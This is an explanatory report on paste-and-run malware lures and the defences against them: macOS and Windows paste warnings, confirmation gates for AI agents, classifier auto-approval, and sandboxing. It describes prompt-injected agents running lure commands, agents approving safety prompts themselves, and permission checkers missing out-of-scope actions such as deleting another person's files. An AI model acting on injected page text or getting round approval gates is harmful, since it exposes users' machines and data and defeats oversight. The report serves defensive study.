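| macOS, known malware | Contact with a known malicious site, or behaviour typical of malware | Yes, through what the command does | Apple describes no way to |

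The table shows a trade-off between the two kinds of check. A provenance check can cover a command that nobody has seen before, but it can't distinguish a genuine installation page from a lure if both are open in Safari, so Apple has to leave the decision to the user. The malware block can refuse a command outright because XProtect has evidence about it, but it will miss an attack that uses a new server and unfamiliar behaviour. Apple runs both checks and gets some of the benefit of each. Chrome's check on copied commands could add further protection because it covers people whom Apple exempts.

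Wardle's main complaint is that Apple grants the permission needed to use the paste event only to its own software. macOS blocked him from using the event in an ordinary security tool, and his test program worked only because he had switched off some of the virtual machine's protections. With access to the event, BlockBlock could catch pastes that it now misses and consider their source. Other companies could offer a stricter warning for developers, or let an employer decide which apps its staff may paste from.

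Privacy may be a good reason for Apple's restriction. Wardle's test program received the full text of every paste on the machine, which could include passwords and private messages. He decided against having BlockBlock read the clipboard continuously, partly because of privacy. But Apple could release a narrower version of the event that covers only pastes into terminals and gives the source without the text. That would support a provenance check while revealing very little.

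### How the Mac protections have held up

On 8 April 2026, 15 days after the new warning's release, the security company Jamf reported a campaign that got around it by using Script Editor, another built-in Mac application, instead of Terminal (Xhaflaire, 2026, *ClickFix technique uses Script Editor instead of Terminal on macOS*). macOS 26.4 already showed an extra prompt in Script Editor. Apple now also lists a malware scan for scripts among its protections, but doesn't present it as a response to the campaign.

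Xhaflaire and Oakley both treat the campaign as a reaction to Apple's warning. The timing fits, but criminals had used the same application to deliver malware before, so some might have gone back to it anyway. Oakley criticizes Apple more broadly for blocking one route at a time while macOS offers seemingly endless others. He would rather someone changed the habit behind the attacks. Search engines, and now chatbots, routinely answer questions about Macs with commands to paste, so people have learned to run text they can't read. *macOS 26.4 Paste Protection* (2026), a blog roundup of the early analyses, puts some of the blame on Apple for hiding or moving the ordinary controls, which makes it simpler to give people a command.

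Lures that use Terminal have also continued. In July 2026, SC Media's *New macOS stealer uses social engineering and coercion* (2026) covered ClickLock, a program that steals passwords and makes the Mac unusable until the victim enters their password. The attack begins when the victim pastes a command into Terminal. The security company Group-IB counted at least 100 victims in 33 countries over about two months, all after the release of macOS 26.4. The victims could have had an older version, belonged to an exempt group, or seen the warning and pasted anyway. Each explanation would call for a different remedy, but the count doesn't show which ones apply.

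Apple's protection has blocked the malicious command in at least one real attack, in which a fake HBO Max advertisement on Reddit led Mac users to a lure page (Chris, 2026, *ClickFix-Angriff über Reddit*). This case shows that the protection can work, but not how often it does. Apple could supply that figure by publishing how many people see the first alert and how many of them go on to paste.

### What Windows offers at paste time

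Windows appears to have no equivalent of Apple's alert as of late 2026, though Windows Terminal still has its two older warnings. Microsoft's *Windows Terminal Preview 1.25 Release* (March 2026) lists no new protection for pasting. An April update added a security warning, but for links that might harm the computer, according to NewReleases' *github microsoft/terminal v1.25.1171.0*.

The Run dialog matters more, because most Windows lures send people there. Microsoft rebuilt it in 2026 and began offering the new version to people who test early versions of Windows. *The new Run dialog* (2026) discusses its speed and appearance but doesn't mention any check on pasted text. Microsoft's *Think before you ClickFix* (2025) recommends that organisations educate their users and disable the dialog for people who don't need it. *TerminalFix looks like ClickFix, but delivers a very different payload*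 (September 2026), from the security company Malwarebytes, describes a new Windows campaign. Its advice to readers mentions the Mac's paste warning but no comparable warning in Windows.

Microsoft's developers measured how people use the Run dialog and confirmed that some paste text into it only to remove the formatting, then copy it out without running anything. An alert on every paste would bother these people for no reason. Showing the alert only when someone tries to run the pasted text would avoid this and still be in time to stop an attack.

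Windows already has much of the data needed for the clipboard label that text/plain suggests. The blog's writer, who works on Microsoft's Defender security software, points out that browsers attach the source page's web address to copied text. Internet Explorer began doing this in 2011, and Chromium and Firefox have their own versions. A program that receives the text could use the address to check the trust level Windows assigns to the site.

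This would be more precise than Apple's check in one respect. Apple's check depends on the source app, so it treats all websites the same, whereas Windows could use the address to tell a software project's own site from an unknown page. But only text from browsers comes with an address, so lures that arrive through a chat or email program would also need a check on the app. Windows also accepts commands in many places besides the Run dialog, and text/plain warns that protecting that dialog alone might not be enough, as the April campaign on Macs also suggests.

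### When an agent does the pasting

Neither Apple's documentation nor the published analyses of its warning cover agents that control a computer, so the following is an inference from the warning's design. If an agent on its user's Mac copies a command from a Safari page and pastes it into Terminal, macOS should detect the same source and target as it would for a person, and the provenance check should apply.

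In practice, the alert often won't appear, because it depends on the Mac's history. An agent that can reach a terminal probably runs on a machine with developer tools, which keep the warning off. Even without them, Terminal records only when it was last opened, and an agent's use presumably counts as much as a person's. An agent that opens Terminal every week would therefore keep the warning off for the Mac's owner too, who may never have used Terminal and is the kind of person Apple meant to protect.

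The check also depends on how the agent moves text. Some agent software might place text on the clipboard itself before pasting it. macOS could then record that software as the source, even though the command came from a web page, and the software may not be among the 74 listed apps. Like the browsers' clipboard checks, Apple's alert misses commands that an agent types or passes to a tool. Agents may increasingly work that way. In June 2026 Microsoft announced Intelligent Terminal, an experimental version of Windows Terminal with built-in support for agents, which have little need for a clipboard when they work inside the terminal.

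If the alert appears, the agent may be the one to answer it, and it can choose to paste anyway unless macOS restricts the button to real mouse clicks. Apple asks the user to confirm that they trust the source, but an agent that has accepted the page's claim about the command already trusts it. By Codega's account, pasting anyway would also permanently turn off the warning for both the user and the agent.

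Apple designed the alert to interrupt a person who is about to do something unusual. For the alert to work with an agent, macOS would have to recognise that software is controlling the keyboard and mouse, ignore the exemptions then, and accept an answer only from the user. If the user is away, the paste should stay blocked.

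## Confirmation before an agent uses the terminal

The software that runs an agent can include a confirmation gate, which requires the agent to get a person's approval before it acts. Unlike Apple's paste alert, a gate can also cover commands that the agent types or passes to a tool.

### How a gate works

The model requests an action, such as clicking a button or running a command, and ordinary software carries it out. The software can first check whether the action needs approval, either by applying a fixed rule, such as requiring approval for every command, or by using another model to rate the risk. If approval is needed, the software pauses the run and shows the user a description of the action. If the user refuses, the software sends the refusal to the model, which can then try something else.

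Approval may cover one action or a whole class of actions. Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft assistant for email, meetings and documents, offers both. According to Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork*, it previews an email before sending it. The user can approve that email alone or choose "Always allow", which skips the question for similar actions in the same conversation. Some approvals cover more than people may realise. Windows apps can use connectors, which are programs that link AI agents to other apps and data. Microsoft explains that if the user lets one connector read personal files, every connector that the same app uses gets that access.

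Almost any class of commands is too broad to always allow. Someone who always allows Python has in effect allowed everything, because a Python program can start other programs. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of the users in its internal traffic had done this.

The software also has to do what the person approved. A web page can change between a person's approval of a click and the click itself, so a code sample in OpenAI's developer guide checks the target again just before clicking. The guide also recommends that the model GPT-6 Astra operate computers by writing short scripts, each of which can combine several actions. This makes approval harder, because the user has to either read code or approve several actions without knowing exactly what they will do.

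### Why the gate should be outside the model

Developers can train a model to stop and ask before risky actions, but this depends on the model recognising the risk, and it may mistake a lure's command for a routine step. Software outside the model can hold the command even if the model judges it safe. Microsoft states the principle that an agent "cannot be its own security authority" in an October 2026 post about restricting agents in Windows.

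Google uses fixed rules and models together for Gemini in Chrome, an agent that works inside the browser. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) explains that Chrome checks addresses against a list of sensitive sites, such as banks, and asks the user before the agent opens one. The agent also needs permission to sign in with a saved password, which the model can't read. The agent "will try to pause" before purchases, messages and other consequential actions. A persuasive page can't change the list of sensitive sites, but the list can leave some out. A model can recognise some risks that nobody listed, but it may miss others.

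Anthropic's 2025 documentation for its computer-use tool says that classifiers check screenshots for prompt injections and, if they find one, steer the model to ask the user for confirmation before its next action. The detection happens outside the model, but the safeguard still depends on the model to respond as directed. Developers whose agents run unattended can ask Anthropic to turn this protection off.

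An outside gate is also useless if an attacker can disable it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, often works on projects written by strangers, and a project can include its own settings file. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), that file can't turn on either the mode that skips permission checks or the "auto mode" in which a classifier reviews actions instead of the user.

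### Which products ask before running a command

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can also operate ordinary Mac apps. OpenAI's *Computer Use* says that Codex asks before using each app, and the user can choose to always allow that app. Codex can't operate terminal apps, because doing so could bypass its other security rules. It also can't approve the Mac's own security prompts.

Codex runs commands through a separate tool. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that network access is off by default and that a sandbox limits which files Codex can touch. Under the common "on-request" setting, Codex runs commands freely within those limits and asks for approval to go beyond them. A lure's command usually has to download something, so it should either fail or trigger a request for approval. For its own staff, OpenAI also requires approval before Codex contacts an unfamiliar domain. This would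 stop many lures, even those with harmless-looking commands, because the rule depends on where the command connects.

OpenAI's earlier browser agent, Operator, asked for confirmation before "critical actions". This can stop a lure only if opening a terminal counts as critical. When other companies build agents with OpenAI's models, their own software controls the permissions. OpenAI advises them to ask for approval before changes, and its booking demonstration asks before submitting a reservation. But apart from OpenAI's own safety checks, a command triggers a confirmation prompt only if the developer has added one.

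Claude Code now asks users for approval less often. It originally required approval for every command and file change by default, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on several paid plans have started in auto mode, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and the handbook reports that a later version extended this to every plan. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps. In auto mode, a classifier usually checks commands without a person seeing the check. Claude Code returns to manual approval after blocking three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Users can also write rules that always require an approval prompt for particular commands, and Anthropic says these rules take effect before the classifier runs.

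Microsoft's experimental agent workspace gives an agent its own account and desktop on a Windows computer. *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) says that the feature is off by default and that Windows asks before giving an agent access to personal folders. However, the agent can use any app installed for all users. That includes Windows' command-line programs, so an agent could presumably open one without triggering a prompt.

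Microsoft has since given its Copilot assistant more access. *Microsoft Copilot Gets File and App Control in Windows* (Chen, 2026) reports that an October update lets it organise local files, diagnose problems and write code, which runs inside a restricted container. The forum tutorial *Enable or Disable Copilot Cowork to Automatically Take Actions in Copilot app* lists Copilot Cowork actions that always require the user, including payments, messages and "security related changes". A malicious command would count as a security-related change, but Copilot would first have to recognise that the command was malicious.

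| Product | What leads to a question for the user | Does a terminal or command trigger one by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | Using a new app, or going beyond the sandbox | It can't operate terminal apps; its own commands trigger one when they need wider access |
| Agents built on OpenAI's models | Whatever the developer chooses, plus OpenAI's safety checks | Only if the developer adds a gate |
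| Anthropic's computer-use tool | A screenshot that seems to contain a prompt injection | No, unless the screen looks suspicious |
| Claude Code | Repeated blocks by the classifier, or the user's own rules | Usually not; a classifier decides |
| Gemini in Chrome | Sensitive sites, saved passwords, purchases, messages | Google describes no such gate; the agent works in browser tabs |
| Windows agent workspace | Access to personal folders and connectors | Microsoft describes no such gate |

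Most of these confirmation questions are about actions that users already know are serious, such as paying or sending a message, but a paste-and-run lure makes a serious action look minor.

### How carefully people read requests

People do heed some warnings. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million security warnings that Firefox and Chrome showed to real users. People continued past about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. For warnings about insecure connections, they continued past a third of Firefox's and 70.2% of Chrome's. Akhawe and Felt concluded that a warning's design can make a large difference to whether people heed it.

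Most people rarely see a malware warning, but a coding agent may ask for permission dozens of times a day. This can lead to approval fatigue, in which people approve requests without reading them because almost all earlier ones were harmless. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%.

These figures alone don't prove that people had stopped reading. If 97% of the requests were harmless, a perfectly careful user would also approve 97% of them. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they are willing to say no. But people reject plans for many reasons unrelated to safety.

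A controlled study gives much better evidence. Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

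The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, although the people who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest. Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because more than four-fifths of the testers approved the command even near the start. OpenAI mentions lack of expertise as another reason, but these testers were professionals, so inattention may be more likely here.

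The test environment probably made people less careful, since they were working on someone else's code and had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show that its classifier beats manual review. Still, these effects would have to be very large for 13.6% to count as a good result.

Many users bypass some or all confirmation prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to allow some commands automatically. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips permission checks. Prompting too often can therefore lead people to turn off confirmation entirely.

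### Letting a classifier approve the low-risk actions

OpenAI and Anthropic let models answer most approval requests. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a second agent that reviews Codex's requests to go beyond its sandbox, without changing the sandbox itself. OpenAI says the reviewer's policy covers theft of private data, searches for passwords, lasting damage to security and irreversible destruction. It reports that Codex stops to ask a person about 200 times less often with Auto-review, which approves around 99% of the requests it receives.

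Claude Code's auto mode allows edits inside the project and actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file. It sends everything else, including every other command, to a two-stage classifier. The first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is biased towards blocking. If it blocks the action, the second stage reasons about the same material before making the final decision. If the second stage also blocks the action, Claude has to find a safer approach.

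Anthropic tested an early version on harmless actions by its employees, on real cases in which Claude had gone too far, and on artificial attempts to send private data out.

| Measure | Actions tested | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (false positive rate) | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions missed | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data thefts missed | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

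The second stage removes most of the false alarms but also lets through some dangerous actions that the first caught. The system wrongly blocks about one harmless action in 250 (a false positive rate of 0.4%), and Claude can usually recover by trying another way. The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. For example, if a user asked Claude to tidy up proposed changes, the classifier might treat this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Users can make the same mistake, but they know what they meant by the request.

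Later tests had mixed results. Anthropic had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, insert attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement wasn't limited to attacks Anthropic had seen, because Apollo kept some secret and the new version caught about half of the secret attacks that the old one had missed.

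Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested 72 indirect prompt injections ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But with permission checks off, only 0.09% succeeded on average, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the success rate was 19.03% with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. Full access also removes the sandbox, so Auto-review may not account for the whole difference. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

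### When the user never stated the limits

An independent test shows that these classifiers can make serious mistakes when a request is vague. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code 128 maintenance tasks each, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, and recorded how each agent's permission checker judged its actions. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The agent tried to delete another person's files, and the checker approved it.

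| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

These results are much worse than Anthropic's, mainly because the tasks were different. Anthropic measured false alarms on ordinary work, while Yang and colleagues chose tasks in which the agent had to work out what it was allowed to change. In 132 of the 143 out-of-scope cases, neither the user's request nor anything the agent had read contained the rule that the agent broke, so the checkers had no access to it.

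Yang and colleagues then added the missing rules to the requests and had the checkers judge the same actions again. The miss rates for the three products fell to between 8% and 26%, and the share of authorised actions they blocked fell to 2% or 3%. Stronger models and more information about the files had not consistently improved the results. When the agents repeated the tasks with the rules in place, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

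The same study included prompt-injection tasks, but all 143 out-of-scope actions came from the maintenance tasks, so it doesn't show how well the checkers would stop an injected command. It does suggest an easy precaution against lures, which is to state in the task which tools the agent may use. An instruction like "Book a hotel, using only the browser" gives the model and the checker a clear reason to reject the use of a terminal.

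### A hotel booking that leads to a terminal

Suppose someone asks an agent to book two nights in Porto, then steps away. The agent finds a room on a small booking site, which shows a verification page with instructions to run a command. The agent thinks running the command is part of the booking and asks to open a terminal.

When a confirmation prompt shows only the action, a user who returns to the computer after asking for a hotel booking sees a request to open the terminal. They don't know why the agent needs a terminal, but they may not have understood many of its earlier steps either, and opening a terminal does no harm by itself. If they approve, the next prompt shows a command they can't read, and by then refusing seems to put the booking at risk.

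A better gate would also show the user's original request, the page's address, and the fact that the command came from that page. The user could then see that a command from a hotel website would run a program on their computer, and they could find this strange without understanding the command. The gate could even state the rule from the awareness campaigns, that genuine verification checks never require anyone to run a command. The user would see the rule when they need it, rather than months earlier on a training page.

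The gate's software should write this description from its own records. If the agent writes it, the user may read that the agent needs to complete a security check before it can book the room, and this will sound sincere because the agent believes it. Anthropic similarly removes Claude's comments from its classifier's input so that Claude can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. Quoting the page at length would be even worse, because the user would be reading the lure.

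To show where a command came from, the software needs a record of its origin. Jones and colleagues found that current computer-use agents don't keep one. As a partial substitute, the software could compare each command with the text of recently opened pages and with anything those pages had copied to the clipboard, but this would miss commands that the agent had reworded.

A classifier can catch the attack in the hotel case without access to the page. Anthropic's classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions, so text on a page can't mislead it directly. In this case it would receive a request for a hotel room followed by a command to download and run a program, and that mismatch should be enough to identify the attack. Google designed a similar check for Gemini in Chrome. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, receives a summary of each proposed action, but not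 the page's text, and vetoes actions that don't serve the user's goal. Google still described it as part of Chrome's agent in August 2026.

Hiding the page is a bigger drawback when the user has asked for software. If the task is to install a video editor, the user wants the agent to download and run a program, and neither check can tell from the page's text that an attacker has altered the page. A person approving the command has the same problem, because the command fits the request and only the page's address or the download server might look wrong. OpenAI's reviewer has more information because, according to Yang and colleagues, it can read shortened versions of what the agent read and look things up itself. That could expose a false address, but it could also let a lure's text influence the reviewer.

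### The person at the gate

A confirmation gate gives the decision back to a person, who may believe the same lure. Most people who don't know what the Run dialog does won't know what a terminal does either. But that person has some advantages over someone who visits the lure page directly. The gate can show them the command, which the page would have copied without showing it. They haven't ticked a box or started following instructions, so they have less reason to carry on. They also know what they wanted, whereas the agent has only the words of the request.

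A person asked to approve an agent's use of the terminal knows much less about what happened than someone who opened the lure page themselves. Someone on the page can notice that the site looks odd or that the verification check appeared for no reason. The person approving the action sees a short description of a page they never visited, possibly an hour after making the request. They may also trust the agent more than they would trust an unknown website, and assume that it has already ruled out anything dangerous.

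Adding a person after a classifier may not help much. In Anthropic's study, the classifier allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the human testers caught only six of those. But those testers had to answer every prompt. People who see one request a week, with a clear reason for it, may read it more carefully. Developers could test this by showing people only the requests that the classifier rates as doubtful and counting how many dangerous ones they refuse.

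Some agents can also pass the lure to the user without any confirmation step. Developers often train agents to leave verification checks to the user, and Claude may have done this in some of Rehberger's tests. Copilot may also ask the user to take over when a site requires manual steps. If the verification page is a lure, the agent avoids it but sends the user there to complete the check. The user wants to finish the step so the agent can continue, and may therefore be especially likely to follow the page's instructions. The handover message should warn the user not to run anything as part of the check. If the agent can see that the instructions include running a command, it should leave the site and continue the task elsewhere.

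## Limiting what a person or an agent can run

A deceived person can still approve a malicious command at a confirmation gate. An employer or an agent's developer can instead remove the ability to run it. This works even when the lure deceives its target, but it also hinders people and agents who have a good reason to run commands. This section covers the measures for people first, starting with the one that disrupts the least work.

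### Turning off the Run dialog

Most Windows lures send people to the Run dialog, which many office workers never open. In October 2026 the security company Huntress introduced a control that limits access to it. According to Capstone Technologies Group's *Huntress Managed ESPM Attack Reduction Disrupts ClickFix PowerShell Abuse*, the control blocks the keyboard shortcut that opens the dialog, but only for users with no history of using it, so an administrator who uses the shortcut every day keeps it.

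Blocking the shortcut doesn't require anyone to recognise the lure. Capstone Technologies Group describes an employee who came across a lure on what looked like a spa's ordinary website, with a valid security certificate and no warning from Chrome. Page detection had failed by then, but a blocked shortcut could still have stopped the attack.

Huntress supports the control with figures on how common ClickFix is. IT Business Net's *Huntress Announces Availability of Managed ESPM* (2026), a company press release, says that ClickFix made up 31% of malicious activity on endpoints (computers and similar devices) over 90 days. Capstone Technologies Group describes the same 31% as a share of the signals that reach Huntress's analysts. One attack can produce several signals, so this needn't mean 31% of attacks. Huntress's *That “Friendly” Prompt is ClickFix* says that ClickFix accounts for more than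 half of all malware loader activity. For comparison, Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) puts ClickFix at 12.8% of the intrusions that Microsoft Defender observed between June 2025 and June 2026.

None of these figures shows whether infections fell where Huntress turned the block on. More than a million Windows computers took part in early access to the wider product, and customers move from a learning mode to a preview and then to blocking. Huntress could find out by comparing infections on computers that block the shortcut with infections on similar computers still in learning mode.

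Other employers can use group policy to turn the dialog off for everyone who doesn't need it, as Microsoft recommends. Taggart Tech scores this approach 3 out of 5 for effectiveness and 5 out of 5 for annoyance. The full version disables every shortcut that uses the Windows key and stops people from opening network folders by typing their address in File Explorer. The IT staff who would have to introduce this policy suffer most from it.

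Taggart Tech prefers a narrower setting that disables only the shortcuts leading to the dialog, and scores it 4 for effectiveness and 2 for annoyance. These scores are one practitioner's judgement from May 2025, but they show how much the choice of setting affects annoyance. Knowledgeable users can reverse the setting, but that matters little when the aim is to protect people who don't know what the dialog is. Another option is to reassign the shortcut so that it opens a message asking whether a website told the person to press it.

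The policy is easy to deploy in a company that runs Active Directory, Microsoft's older system for managing office computers. A company that uses only Microsoft's cloud-based replacement needs a script, which DAK (2026) explains in *The Return of the Albanian Computer Virus*. The policy doesn't stop every lure, although DAK writes that it wholly prevents users from attempting the action. In August 2026, Patil, Natarajan and Raghavan described lures that send people to a terminal instead of the Run dialog, in *TerminalFix campaign deploys a reverse tunnel through multistage intrusion*. Other lures use File Explorer, although Arctic Wolf notes that a registry setting (an entry in Windows' settings database) that disables the Run shortcut also stops commands in File Explorer's address bar. In *The ClickFix Attack That Wasn't*, Huntress praises disabling the dialog only as a defense against traditional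 ClickFix attacks.

Microsoft is responding to this spread with a measure that covers the Run dialog, terminals and File Explorer together. In November 2026 it announced that Defender now watches the clipboard for malicious commands copied from web pages. A second feature, which clears such a command before the person can paste it, should reach all devices running Defender Antivirus by the end of the year. The measure doesn't inconvenience most people, but it relies partly on checking the command's content, so a command that Defender doesn't recognise will still get through. Disabling the Run dialog blocks any command there, whether or not Defender recognises it, so the two measures complement each other.

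### Removing administrator rights

Someone without administrator rights can't change protected parts of the system or install software for every user, and neither can malware that runs under their account. This makes it much harder for a pasted command to install a rootkit or turn off security software. Ordinary office staff lose little, though they have to ask for help when they need a new program. A household can get the same benefit by using a standard account for daily work.

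The measure does little against information stealers, the programs that lures most often deliver. They mainly collect saved passwords, browser sessions and documents, all of which the user can already read.

In a Mac campaign that Microsoft analysed in 2025, the command kept prompting the victim for their password until they entered the right one, then used it to remove a safety label from the downloaded malware. On a standard account, the password would normally not have given the command the administrator powers it needed for that step, but the attacker would still have had the password.

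### Restricting script interpreters

A script interpreter is a program that carries out instructions written as text. According to Microsoft, PowerShell is the interpreter that appears most often in ClickFix commands. But Taggart Tech gives blocking PowerShell the worst scores in its ranking, 1 for effectiveness and 5 for annoyance.

Windows and company software constantly run PowerShell in the background, often under the user's own account, for example to set up the computer when someone signs in. A vendor that Taggart Tech questioned had seen organisations block PowerShell successfully only on isolated, highly sensitive networks. Attackers can also use other programs. The lures that Taggart Tech had encountered used several that come with Windows, and Sophos' *ClickFix campaign abuses Deno runtime for infostealer delivery* describes a lure that used Deno, a legitimate program for running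 JavaScript.

Partial restrictions are more practical. Microsoft suggests requiring a trusted digital signature on PowerShell scripts. The requirement applies to script files, so it can stop a script that the pasted command downloads and saves, but not the pasted command itself.

Microsoft also suggests a rule in App Control, a Windows tool that decides which programs may start. The rule would block Windows' own programs, including PowerShell, from being started from the Run dialog. Background jobs would still run. Like Apple's paste alert, this is a provenance check. But the dialog is part of Windows Explorer, which also runs the desktop, so a rule written for Explorer as a whole could block an administrator who opens PowerShell from an icon.

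Attack surface reduction rules, another Windows feature, block certain risky behaviour by programs and scripts. Microsoft's *Is attack surface reduction part of Windows?* says the full set requires an enterprise licence, so a small business may not have all of them. Employers who worry about interrupting work can choose a warn mode, which lets a user unblock the content for 24 hours, according to Microsoft's *Attack surface reduction rules overview*. This is a sensible compromise for most false alarms, but with a lure it leaves the decision to someone who is trying to complete a verification check and sees the block as one more obstacle.

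### Allowing only approved programs

The strictest measure is an allowlist, which lets a computer run only programs the employer has approved. It can stop malware that no security company has seen, because the malware isn't on the list.

Building the list takes months. Huntress' *App Control for the 99%* summarises the usual guidance as four to six weeks of planning, six to twelve weeks of recording what people run, and three to six weeks of gradual enforcement, for a total of 13 to 24 weeks. Someone then has to maintain the list for as long as the company uses it. Projects fail because the list blocks software the business depends on, or because requests for exceptions arrive faster than administrators can handle them. Huntress sells a simpler alternative, so it has a reason to stress the difficulty, but each of these problems follows from blocking everything unfamiliar.

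Huntress' alternative is an allowlist for one category, remote-access tools, which let one person control another's computer. The June 2025 campaign that impersonated the US Social Security Administration tried to install one of these tools, ScreenConnect. It is a legitimate product that many IT departments use, so a malware scanner may leave it alone. Huntress' control blocks any remote-access tool that a customer hasn't authorised, as well as an attacker's own copy of an authorised one. Huntress estimates that blocking unauthorised tools could have prevented 32% of the incidents it had seen that year, although that figure covers all kinds of attack, not only lures.

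An allowlist that covers only program files can also miss paste-and-run attacks, because the pasted command starts programs that are part of Windows, which every allowlist has to include, and the malware often runs in memory inside them. The list therefore has to cover scripts too.

Individuals can use Smart App Control, a Windows 11 feature that blocks apps Microsoft has no good reason to trust. Anyone who turned it off to run one blocked program used to be unable to turn it on again, but Microsoft removed that restriction in April 2026, according to text/plain's *Cybersecurity Metaphors*.

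| Measure | What it stops | What it breaks | Who can deploy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking the Run shortcut for people who never use it | Lures that depend on the shortcut | Almost nothing | Huntress customers |
| Turning off the Run dialog | The same lures, for everyone covered | Other shortcuts and some File Explorer functions, depending on the setting | Employers that manage Windows centrally |
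| Removing administrator rights | Many changes to the system itself | Installing software without help | Any employer or household |
| Restricting interpreters | Some commands and downloaded scripts | Background jobs, if the rules are too strict | Employers with skilled administrators |
| Allowing only approved programs | Most unknown programs | Any useful program missing from the list | Employers with staff to maintain it; individuals through Smart App Control |

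### The argument for limiting the consequences

All these measures assume that some lures will deceive people. OpenAI makes the same assumption about agents. In December 2025 it wrote that prompt injection, much like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines prompt injection as a type of social engineering.

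OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) develops this into an argument about design. It starts with an attack email, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that looked like a follow-up to a meeting about restructuring. Among ordinary requests, the email said that the reader's AI assistant was authorised to look up an employee's details and submit them to a compliance system. The attack worked half the time in a test where the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails.

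A filter would struggle with this email because nothing in it looks like an attack. To block it, the filter would need to determine whether the company had such a system and had authorised the assistant to use it. OpenAI compares this to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. A fake verification check poses the same problem because its claim that visitors must complete a certain step is also a lie written in ordinary language.

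OpenAI concludes that developers should design agents so that "the impact of manipulation is constrained, even if some attacks succeed". It compares an agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. The employer trains the worker to spot dishonest customers but expects some to succeed anyway, so the company's software caps the refund whether or not the worker is deceived.

OpenAI also describes an attack as needing a source, which is a way to influence the agent, and a sink, which is an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. In a paste-and-run attack, the lure page is the source and the terminal is the sink. Removing the sink avoids the need to judge every page correctly, which removing the source would require. Suppose a company's agents encounter 10,000 lures in a year and refuse 99.9% of them. They still run ten malicious commands, and better training might reduce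 that to one. Agents with no way to run commands would run none, even when they believed the page.

The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls the comparison between prompt injection and human scams misleading. Models do indeed separate their user's instructions from a page's text less reliably than people do. Developers might one day fix this, but they may not try very hard if they regard prompt injection as permanent, like fraud.

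But the case for limits holds regardless of that comparison, because test results from Anthropic and OpenAI show that some attacks succeed on the models people use now. A harder objection is that models are improving quickly. Attacks on Claude Fable 5.1 almost never succeeded in Anthropic's computer-use tests, and OpenAI expects a sufficiently intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person. If the success rate falls far enough, burdensome limits may no longer be worthwhile. Limits that are easy to live with will be worth keeping for much longer, because one successful command can give an attacker control of the whole computer.

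### What developers can take away from an agent

The simplest limit is to give an agent no terminal unless its task needs one. OpenAI advises developers to ask what controls a human employee would have in a similar situation. A clerk who books hotels doesn't need to install software, and neither does an agent doing the same job. Even without a command tool, an agent that controls a full desktop can open a terminal on the screen, as Rehberger's agent did. The developer therefore also has to remove the terminal from the desktop or block the agent from using it, as OpenAI does when Codex controls Mac apps.

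Running the agent under a separate account, as in Microsoft's agent workspace, keeps a malicious command out of the user's personal folders unless the user has granted access. Running it on a separate machine protects everything on the user's computer, though the agent's machine may also hold secrets.

A sandbox needs to limit both files and network connections. If it limits only files, there is little for a malicious command to steal, but the command can still download malware, and if it limits only the network, the command can still damage files, though it can't send them anywhere. Cutting off the network, as Codex does by default, should be enough to stop most lures. If the task needs the internet, the developer can permit a list of sites. That list needs care, because Microsoft has found attackers storing the first piece of their malware on ordinary code-sharing and content-delivery services,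 which a programmer might want to permit.

Developers can also withhold credentials from an agent. OpenAI advises people to keep its agent logged out of their accounts when possible, according to The Decoder. If the agent has to sign in, other software can enter the password without showing it to the model, as Chrome does for Gemini. This protects the password, but an attacker who controls the agent can still use the account while the agent is signed in.

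| Limit | What a lure could still achieve | What the agent can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| No terminal | No command, unless the agent can open a terminal on the desktop | Most programming and system repair |
| Separate account on the user's computer | Misuse of installed programs and any shared folders | Use the user's files without asking |
| Separate machine | Theft of whatever the task or developer put there | Work in the user's own open apps |
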